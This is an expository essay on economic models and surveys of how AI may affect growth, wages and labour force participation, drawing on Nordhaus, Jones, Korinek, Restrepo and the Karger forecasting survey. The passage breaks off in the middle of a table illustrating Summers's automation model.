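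Furman guessed in July that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total to growth since 2019. That is a tiny part of the growth over the period, but it is about half of the GDP gain Acemoglu expected over ten years, and nearly all of it would have come in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because Furman's figure is a judgment rather than a calculation. But if Furman is even nearly right, Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, since few firms had begun to use AI heavily.

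Ilian Mihov of INSEAD disagrees that AI has raised economy-wide productivity at all. In the same article he said that growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), and that by his calculation TFP had fallen in 2026.

The J-curve could also explain Mihov's numbers. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it so far, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not used it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and made large gains. He expects the first two groups to catch up, and thinks labour productivity growth could rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, well below the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Baily, Byrne and colleagues also think generative AI will raise productivity, but stress that economies have historically taken a long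 time to absorb such technologies.

Spending on AI can raise GDP before anyone uses the technology productively, because building data centres is economic activity. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Furman warned that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, perhaps making up half of the difference. The 92% also took no account of how much of the equipment was imported, yet people often cite it as proof that AI was holding up the economy.

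Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, made a fuller estimate in November using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that was spent on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points.

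These gains come from higher demand, so they are separate from those in Acemoglu's formula and could disappear if the boom ended. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large", and his simulation excludes them. He notes that it is only one model. A larger import share, which trade data suggest is possible, would make the effect of the buildout even smaller.

Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon. If productivity growth has averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, it would have to average less than roughly 1.2% a year for the remaining years through 2029 for Gordon to win. But the bet covers growth from any source, and much of Brynjolfsson's lead comes from years when hardly any firms used generative AI.

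## Growth models in which machines can do nearly every task

Acemoglu's formula applies when AI cuts the cost of a limited set of tasks. It can't show what would happen if machines could do nearly every task, a question that economists left to futurists for decades. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good imagined a machine that could design better machines than people can, which he thought would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers used "the singularity" to mean the point at which progress runs away like this. In most growth models, output per person instead kept growing steadily, as it had in the US since 1870, at about 2% a year.

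### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, put the idea into an ordinary growth model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He warned economists that his account of the idea's history was likely to "resemble science fiction".

His result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative costs change. When it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on the input that is getting cheaper, and when it is below 1, they spend a shrinking share. If computers and software substitute easily for labour, they eventually account for nearly all production, and because production also makes more computers, growth accelerates without limit. If they substitute poorly, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops affecting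 growth.

In his worked example, the workforce is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The 2017 version of the paper compares six signs of such a process with US data.

| Sign | US data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
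| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio falling slowly | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though not for computer hardware | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use IT | No broad gains | Negative |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reaches when capital's share of income passes 80%. Extrapolating the trend in capital's share, he expected it to pass 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and concluded that the singularity was not near. The US labour share is now at a record low of 53.0%, which leaves 47% for capital. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in the late 2090s, close to his original estimate.

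These tests are good evidence that no such acceleration had begun, but weaker evidence about whether one will. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that if anyone can build machines that do all work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. That could happen even if earlier data showed no sign of it.

### Machines that make machines and ideas

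An economy can build more machines but not more people, so each extra machine adds less when nobody is free to use it. Machines that need no operators remove that limit. If 100 robots can each build one more robot a year, there will be 200 after one year, 400 after two and 800 after three, even if their design never improves. If better designs let each robot build two in the second year and three in the third, there will be 600 after two years and 2,400 after three, and the growth rate will rise every year.

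Machines could also take over research while people still made the goods. Higher output would pay for more machine researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much technology improves when research effort doubles. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that implies a gain of only about 26%, because ideas get harder to find. Output and the number of machine researchers would then rise by 26%, which would improve technology by another 8%, and the next round would add 3%. The loop would die out after technology had improved by about 41% in total.

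The loop sustains itself only if doubling research at least doubles technology. That may be true of computing. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that researches it, and estimates for software also suggest that doubling research more than doubles technology. But the chip figure is based on the assumption that the industry learned nothing from research elsewhere. Machine researchers might also run short of new data from the real economy.

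Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) combined the two loops in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter for the NBER's first AI conference. They found that growth could accelerate without limit even before machines did everything, if machines did a large enough share of both production and research. This holds only if plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work.

### Bottleneck tasks

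The chapter is better known for the case in which machines can't do every task. Aghion and colleagues started from William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of activities that are hard to make more productive, such as playing a string quartet, to take a growing share of spending. They argued that essential activities that are hard to improve may limit growth, however good people become at everything else.

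Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks, and people produce one unit of each. Total output is the harmonic average of the ten:

output = 10 ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

Here x₁ is the amount of the first task, and so on. If machines do five tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, those five terms fall to zero and output is 10 ÷ 5, or 2. If they do nine tasks, output is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. The table compares this with an ordinary average, in which more of one task can always make up for less of another.

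| Machine output per automated task | Five tasks automated, harmonic average | Nine tasks automated, harmonic average | Five tasks automated, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 500.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | No limit |

The example holds the amount of labour in each remaining task fixed. If displaced workers move into those tasks, the ceilings rise to 4 and 100, but a ceiling remains as long as any task needs people.

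In this version, automation can also continue forever without growth accelerating. If machines in unlimited supply take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and the workers move to the rest, output grows by about 2% a year. Steady growth since 1870 is thus compatible with extensive automation, and growth would speed up only if firms automated the remaining tasks at a faster rate.

Charles Jones of Stanford, one of the chapter's three authors, has since made bottlenecks central to his account of AI. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) calls them weak links. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as its 1970s equivalent, yet researchers are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.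 He also warns that the dangers could arrive sooner because of weak links, since someone can do great damage by using AI to break just one, such as the financial system.

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so on the harmonic formula unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), in one of Jones's illustrative calculations GDP rises by only 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs. The harmonic formula gives 100% for the same change. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, whereas an elasticity of 0.2 would give 19%. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can estimate only from past, much smaller changes.

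In a preliminary draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model of this kind to US history and estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines, and it accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

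Their projections vary widely with the assumed pace. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites one in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, in which the pace of improvement in computing spreads to the whole economy, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Both sides accept that bottlenecks matter, and much of their disagreement is about how quickly AI will remove them.

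### Pay when machines can do all the work

Bottlenecks hold back output but benefit the people who do the bottleneck tasks. In the harmonic example, once machine work is free, all the income goes to workers. In most of these models, wages therefore rise for some time as automation spreads. After that, wages depend on whether firms still need people for any task.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do ever more complex ones. If complexity has no limit and there are enough very complex tasks, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then, as in the simpler task model, if firms automate tasks faster than investors add capital. In one of the scenarios, machines can do everything within five years, according to *Economic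 Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

When Korinek and Suh fitted the model to US data, simulated wages rose, then fell and stayed low. The rise is the firmer result. Trammell and Korinek caution that the same historical data are consistent with very different wages after full automation, so the simulation is poor evidence of how far wages would fall.

Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on robot research, reached a less bleak conclusion about pay in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The paper assumes that computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost and that computing power keeps growing. As in the earlier example of repairs, a person's work is then worth only what it would cost to have a machine do it. Some "supplementary" jobs, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay with people because growth doesn't depend on them. Pay in those jobs has the same cap, because employers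 would automate them if pay went higher.

In the earlier hypothetical economy, 100 workers each earn $60 a day and total output is $10,000. If the computing power to replace one worker costs $80 a day, each worker earns $80, and total pay is $8,000 however many machines there are. Once the economy produces $100,000 a day, workers receive 8% of it, and at $1 million they receive 0.8%. They are better off than before, but their pay no longer rises as the economy grows.

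Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up below their starting level, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. As he acknowledges, the argument fails if workers also need something scarce, such as land, which machine owners could outbid them for. For example, if the computing power to do a worker's job cost $40 a day, workers who could no longer afford land would have to accept $40 a day.

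He also expects the course of automation to depend on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If algorithms are scarce, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of a whole profession, while people whose tasks machines can't yet do earn large temporary wage premiums.

| Model | People and machines | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
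| Aghion and colleagues | Some tasks always need people | Steady growth | Rise with output |
| Nordhaus | Close but imperfect substitutes | Accelerates without limit | Rise ever faster |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines can do every task | Rapid growth | Rise, then collapse |
| Restrepo | Machines can do every task, at a cost | Grows at least as fast as computing power | Settle at the cost of replacing people |
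| Trammell and Korinek, with scarce land | Perfect substitutes, and only machines improve | Rapid growth | Fall |

In the last four rows, output grows rapidly while labour's share of income falls towards zero. The average wage depends on both, so it can rise or fall. In Nordhaus's model, workers' share of income becomes tiny, yet their wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, because people remain slightly different from machines and therefore useful alongside them.

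### The argument for explosive growth

The fullest statement of the case for very fast growth came from outside the main economics journals. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews the arguments that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The case needs roughly four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the work that people do.
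2. Investment can multiply AI workers quickly.
3. More workers also find more ideas, so doubling the inputs more than doubles output.
4. Law, demand and natural resources do not stop the process.

The main economic objection to the first premise is that people have always moved into new tasks. Trammell and Korinek accept that this makes full automation further off than it looks from lists of current tasks. But people have a finite set of abilities, and a machine that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. Restrepo adds that customers who now insist on a human therapist might accept a machine that was always available and far better at the job.

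The usual objection to predictions of sustained rapid growth is that machines need energy, minerals and land, and if output can't grow without more of these, growth must eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn under 5% of income and that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth as sunlight. Even a modest role for land would stop growth from accelerating for ever, but growth could still be very fast. If land earned 5% of income and machines nearly all the rest, technical progress of 1% a year would support output growth of about 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when capital earns a third of income. These are long-run rates, which don't account for the time it takes to build power stations.

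The third premise is about research, which may have bottlenecks of its own. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2018 chapter, argued at the NBER's 2025 conference that even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and users. Inventors also invest in the hope of temporary profits, so fewer people will pay for research if rivals overtake each invention within weeks. Restrepo's model includes machine scientists but has no runaway growth, because he assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate. Yet by his figures, computing power grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year. If that rate continued, output in his model would eventually grow at least as fast, which most people would call explosive.

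Regulation could reserve some tasks for people even if machines could do them. In the harmonic example, reserving a tenth of all tasks would cap output at ten times its present level if labour in those tasks stayed fixed. But an economy that reached that cap within ten years would have grown by an average of 26% a year. A bottleneck of this size would therefore prevent permanent explosive growth but might still allow a decade of it.

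The objection about demand is that people may not want much more of what machines make. Nordhaus tested this with 89 categories of US consumption since 1929 and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time. This has slowed growth by only about 0.1% a year, but it is evidence that spending shifts towards things machines have not made cheap.

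Critics also ask why AI should raise long-run growth when electricity and computers did not. Jones notes that none of the great inventions since 1870 appears to have changed the long-run growth rate, though they may have kept it from falling. Trammell and Korinek answer that growth accelerated sharply in the Industrial Revolution, so a constant rate is the historical exception. Nordhaus was sceptical that a singularity was near, but he thought the comparison with earlier inventions missed the difference between needing fewer workers and needing none. In his example, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots altogether.

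The case for very fast growth is strongest as a conditional claim. If machines could do everything, including building and improving themselves, such growth would follow from fairly standard assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it, mainly because of regulation, physical bottlenecks and doubts about how fast automation could happen.

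### How far the profession has taken up these models

Economics journals and institutions now treat the subject as ordinary research. Nordhaus's paper circulated from 2015 and appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021 (RePEc). Trammell and Korinek's survey began as a working paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020, joined the NBER series in 2023 and appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. Jones published his essay in a symposium on AI in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*).

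The survey's wording became firmer too. In 2020 Trammell and Korinek wrote that AI "may" break the long pattern of stable growth and a stable labour share. In the September 2025 revision they wrote that fully automating production would "dramatically raise the growth rate" and lower the labour share. The wording is firmer partly because the later sentence is only about full automation, but they had also clearly come to regard the result as robust.

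The NBER has done the most to organise the work. Its first AI conference, in 2017, dealt mostly with systems built for narrow tasks. Its 2025 conference on transformative AI produced sixteen studies. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, proposed nine "Grand Challenges" for the field, including growth, income distribution, safety risks, geopolitics and human well-being.

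The group of authors is still small. Korinek co-wrote the survey, the scenarios and the research agenda, and helped organise the conference. Charles Jones co-wrote the 2018 chapter and the 2026 model. Some of the support comes from industry, since Microsoft helps fund the NBER's AI initiative and Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Many of the best-known estimates of AI's effect on growth, including Acemoglu's, still leave out its effect on research.

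## What economists forecast if AI advances rapidly

The survey by Karger and colleagues is a better guide than these growth models to what most economists expect. It includes both all-things-considered forecasts and forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with top records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public.

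### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, regardless of how many people use it. An ability counts only if an AI system is at least as reliable as a human professional and costs no more.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Largely automated labs make quick but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
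| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Publishable novels | Prize-quality novels |
| Robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, with occasional help | Do basic chores in any US home; cars drive themselves anywhere | Do chores and repairs in any home in the world |
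| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at about 61%, almost the same as the AI experts did. But economists differed widely on rapid progress. A quarter gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

### The forecasts and the reasons for them

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. GDP and TFP growth are annual averages over the five years before each date.

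| | Latest figure at the time | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
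| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The 2.5% growth forecast is close to the recent average but more optimistic than most. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine government and private forecasts for 2025–29. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's was higher.

Under rapid AI progress, the economists expected large changes that have precedents. The US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. Growth of 3.5% would make the economy $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion the all-things-considered forecast implies. The AI experts' median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was higher, at 5.3%, but no group's median came near the 30% that some writers on transformative AI discuss.

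The fall in participation to 55% is less familiar, because the annual rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Some of the fall would happen anyway as the population ages. The economists expected participation of 59.2% in 2050 under slow progress, so the 4.2-point difference is a rough measure of AI's effect. With 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. "Lost" may be too strong, since some of these people might choose to stop working. The economists expected unemployment to be only 6% in 2050 even under rapid progress.

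In their written explanations, the economists most often argued that powerful technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others said that trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration could offset gains from AI, and that shortages of chips, energy and data centres could delay its use. Some thought that if AI advanced rapidly, unrest or a mass exit from work could reduce growth.

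Their forecasts of AI use fit this reasoning. In late 2024, people used generative AI in roughly 3% of US working hours. The median economist expected that share to reach 10% in 2030, and only 24% if AI could by then outperform every freelance programmer. On that view, most of what AI could do in 2030 would not affect GDP because nobody would be using it.

The forecasts for occupations are harder to explain. Under rapid progress, AI would surpass people at programming, bookkeeping and legal support, yet the economists expected business and analytical jobs to still make up about a fifth of the labour force in 2050. They expected industrial and construction jobs to fall much more sharply, from 13% to 8%. Their forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 were also unrelated to the exposure scores of Eloundou and her co-authors. They may have thought that demand for white-collar work would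 rise as it got cheaper, or they may have extrapolated from the past forty years, when factory jobs declined and office jobs did not.

The economists were far less sure of their forecasts for rapid progress. Their median range for growth in 2050, meant to contain the true figure with 80% probability, was 1% to 7%. Averaged together, their forecasts imply about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force.

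Of the six policies in the survey, the economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation the most, but only 14% supported it, compared with 57% of the public. Retraining had the most support among the economists, at 72%.

### How a large change of belief can disappear

An economist's overall forecast should be roughly the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. The example below simplifies by treating the survey's medians for 2045–49 as averages. It then raises the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 40% and reduces the chances of the other two scenarios in proportion.

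| | Growth | Survey probability | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 38.6% | 26.9% |
| Moderate | 2.8% | 47.4% | 33.1% |
| Rapid | 3.5% | 14.0% | 40.0% |
| Expected growth | | 2.6% | 2.9% |

This economist now thinks AI is almost three times as likely to soon outperform the best human workers, but expected growth rises only from 2.59% to 2.86%, a change smaller than most forecasters' margin of error. Economists on the Chicago panel could have changed their views in a similar way between 2023 and 2025, even though their votes on growth barely changed.

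The result depends on the 3.5% in the bottom row. In Korinek and Suh's main simulation, full automation raises growth to about 18% a year. If the bottom row used 18% instead, the same change in probabilities would add four percentage points to expected growth. An economist's view of how fast AI will progress therefore affects the forecast a great deal if they expect capable AI to transform the economy, and very little otherwise.

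The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, included a shortened version of the main survey's questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 25%, compared with 10% and 40% in the main survey. Economists in both surveys still forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–29.

LEAP's economists forecast 3.0% growth for 2045–49, half a percentage point more than the main sample. Doubling the probability of rapid progress would explain only about a tenth of a point of the difference. The rest comes from higher growth forecasts in each scenario, including the slow one.

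Karger and colleagues suggest that AI's progress over the winter may have persuaded people, since most of the main survey took place earlier. But the two surveys had different respondents, and LEAP recruited its economists for their work on AI, so the gap may have existed all along.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

Before the survey, many people assumed that economists and AI researchers made different forecasts because they expected different technology. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compiled 14 published forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth, which ranged from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), written after a conference that October, he had also called for more theory and better measurement of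 AI capabilities.

The published forecasts partly support him. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, for example, estimated a gain of about 1% over five years for Europe by reusing Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and cost savings, which describe the AI of 2023. The two highest forecasts in the table come from models in which AI keeps improving until it can do most or all work. One of these models, from the research group Epoch AI, produces growth of 30% a year by 2035. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally predict this, partly because he expected such growth to take longer.

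But the models also differ on the effects of a given amount of automation. In Epoch's model, growth could reach 12% a year or more once AI had automated 30–40% of tasks. In Jones's illustrative calculation, replacing all cognitive labour, which is half of all inputs, raises GDP by 19% in total. The gap comes from different economic assumptions about bottlenecks.

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, as the average squared distance from their mean. The method has three steps:

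1. Each economist gave a low, a middle and a high forecast of growth, first all things considered and then under rapid progress. The team fitted a probability distribution to each set.
2. The team used these and the economist's probability of rapid progress to work out what he or she must expect under slow and moderate progress combined. It dropped anyone whose answers could not fit together, 7% of the economists for growth in 2025–29.
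3. It pooled all the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts.

| Source of the variance | GDP growth, 2025–29 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
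| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth, the second row is about fifty times as large as the last. If Cunningham were right about these economists, the last row would be larger. The AI experts' answers had the same pattern, so it is not limited to economists.

The method can give the opposite answer, as it does in the paper's example of two imaginary forecasters. One expects 8% growth under rapid progress and puts the chance of rapid progress at 40%, while the other expects 6% growth and puts the chance at 10%. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. In this example, uncertainty and disagreement about which scenario will occur account for 89% of the variance.

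The test is limited because the last row depends both on how much economists disagree about the probability of rapid progress and on how much they think it would change growth. The published figures imply that they expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it would not happen, each person's expected growth would have been only half a point from the average. That gives a variance of 0.25, less than the roughly 0.36 contributed by their actual disagreement about growth within scenarios.

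The test is therefore sound for people who, like this sample, think very capable AI would add about one percentage point to growth by 2030. It is weaker evidence about the dispute between economists and the AI researchers who expect growth of 20% or more, because the survey included few such people.

The 2050 results are also harder to interpret because the scenarios stop at 2030, so respondents had to imagine the next twenty years of AI progress for themselves. One economist quoted in the paper expected all three scenarios to converge in AI capability by 2050. In the table, disagreement about AI after 2030 counts as disagreement about economics, which may help explain why the second row, for participation, rises from 11.6% in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people could picture different technology under the same label, since each scenario combines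 software with robots. They think the effect was small because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly expected faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

Some of the best evidence against Cunningham comes from outside the survey, in Moll and Imas's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They agree with technologists that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to something like 10–15%. Since Moll and Imas agree with him about the technology, their disagreement must be about how quickly an economy can turn it into output.

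### Who answered, and what the team did about it

The team contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 of them, about 3%, finished the survey. Of those, 90 were economists, and 69 of the economists met the team's criteria. Such a low response rate could bias the results if people with strong opinions about AI were more willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire, even for $100 an hour. The team knew who had not answered, so it could compare the economists in the final sample with everyone on its invitation list.

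| | Final sample | Invitation pool |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years' experience | 26% | 57% |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| No paper in the top five journals | 63% | 44% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |
| Recruited as well-known economists | 3% | 11% |

The last group included Nobel laureates and current and former members of the Chicago panel, but only two people from it are in the final sample. The survey therefore mainly covers economists who are younger, less prominent and more often European than those in the Chicago polls. Most of its respondents study growth or technology.

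Experienced economists and those outside Europe were underrepresented among respondents, so the team gave their answers more weight. The weights left the all-things-considered growth forecast at 2.5%, but changed others by more than the paper's main text suggests. Under rapid progress, they lowered the economists' forecast for labor force participation in 2050 from 58% to 55%, and for growth from 4.0% to 3.5%. The person with the largest weight counted about four times as much as the average respondent. Whether the 55% forecast represents the profession's view therefore depends on whether a few senior economists are typical of the many who did not reply.

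The team also asked respondents to reconsider inconsistent answers, such as an all-things-considered forecast higher than their forecasts for all three scenarios, and excluded any that remained inconsistent. It queried anyone who disagreed with more than 85% of the sample about whether AI would raise or lower an outcome, which might have pushed dissenters towards the majority. But they could keep their answers, and the whole process lowered the economists' 2025–29 growth forecast under rapid progress only from 3.5% to 3.3%.

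The survey's design may have influenced the answers. Respondents gave the chance that a panel of experts would choose a scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, rather than the chance that the scenario would happen, and the instructions told them how an earlier group had answered. A blog post, *Groupthink*, objected that this was too complicated for members of the public and that removing inconsistent answers favoured people who were good at statistics. The response counts partly support this, as the main growth results use only 261 of the 401 public responses but 64 of the 69 from economists. The survey screen also displayed past data prominently, which Karger and colleagues accept may have kept forecasts close to historical rates.

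*Groupthink* also found it odd that economists expected median income to rise while labour's share of income fell, but the two are compatible. Under rapid progress, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the all-things-considered forecast and the labour share would be 45% instead of 50%, so total pay would still be about 13% higher. The economists expected median household income to be 7% higher.

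### AI and the economy in December 2026

According to the survey, the longest software tasks that AI could complete at least half the time in August 2025 took a professional a little over two hours. As of December 2026, the best systems often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That roughly meets the slow scenario's condition for software four years early, but not the moderate scenario's requirement that AI complete almost all jobs of up to five days.

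In mathematics, AI is well past the slow scenario, in which it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. It has resolved famous open questions, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which Moll and Imas give as their example of the explosion in capabilities. Robots are the main reason an expert panel might still choose a slower scenario. Robotaxis operate only in selected areas, whereas in the moderate scenario they can go anywhere a human driver can.

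The 38.6% probability that economists gave to slow progress now looks too high. But even ruling it out, and dividing its probability between the other two scenarios in proportion to their own probabilities, would raise expected growth in 2045–49 only from 2.6% to about 3.0%.

About 80% of each group surveyed expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with Karger (EconoTimes, *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030*, 2026). The same article reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions". The economists' all-things-considered forecast reaches about that level in 2050, if both figures use today's prices.

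Two of the economic forecasts can already be roughly checked. Labour force participation was 61.8% in November 2026, so half of the fall that the economists expected by the start of 2030 had happened in 22 months. The labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter, below their 2030 forecast of 54.3% and midway between their figures for moderate and rapid AI progress. Retirement and low immigration explain some of the fall in participation, and revisions to the official series may explain part of the change in the labour share.

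## Economists who changed their position in public

Karger and colleagues surveyed each economist once, so their results can't show anybody changing their mind. But a few economists have written about automation often enough for readers to follow their views for a decade or more. These economists may change their forecasts, their emphasis or their policy views, and press reports tend to treat all three as conversions. A change of forecast might be expecting AI to add 10% to GDP instead of 1%. A change of emphasis might be writing about layoffs instead of productivity while keeping the same forecast. An economist who now wants governments to influence how companies design AI has changed a policy view, possibly without expecting anything different from the technology.

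### Lawrence Summers and the Luddites

Summers, a Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary, gave the clearest early statement of doubt by a senior figure. In a 2013 lecture, published as Summers (2014), *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, he recalled the debate about automation when he was a student at MIT in the early 1970s. The "stupid" people, mostly outside economics departments, thought machines would take all the jobs. The "smart" people, such as Robert Solow, understood that more output meant more income and so more demand. Summers said he had thought the smart people were right until a few years before the lecture, but was "not so completely certain now".

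His evidence was the share of American men aged 25 to 54 without a job. It was about one in 20 in the 1950s and 1960s. He extended the trend, adjusted for recessions, and expected the share to reach between one in seven and one in six within a decade. By the mid-2020s it was about one in seven, so his forecast was roughly right.

It is less clear why fewer American men were working. John Cochrane, then at Chicago, replied to Lawrence Summers on his blog, The Grumpy Economist (2014), that men in Bangladesh earn very little and work very hard, as American men did in 1910. He asked why poor opportunities should lead Americans to stop working instead of accepting low pay. Summers had conceded that disability insurance might discourage work, but he thought more people were claiming it largely because of technological and social change.

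He also offered a simple model, in which owners can use a machine in the ordinary way or have it do a worker's job:

Y = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K)

Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. A fraction β of the machines do ordinary work, and each of the others does the work of λ workers. For example, suppose there are 300 machines and 100 workers, λ is 1, and daily output is $100 × √(ordinary machines × (workers + machines doing workers' jobs)).

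| | Ordinary machines | People and machines doing workers' jobs | Output per day | Daily wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
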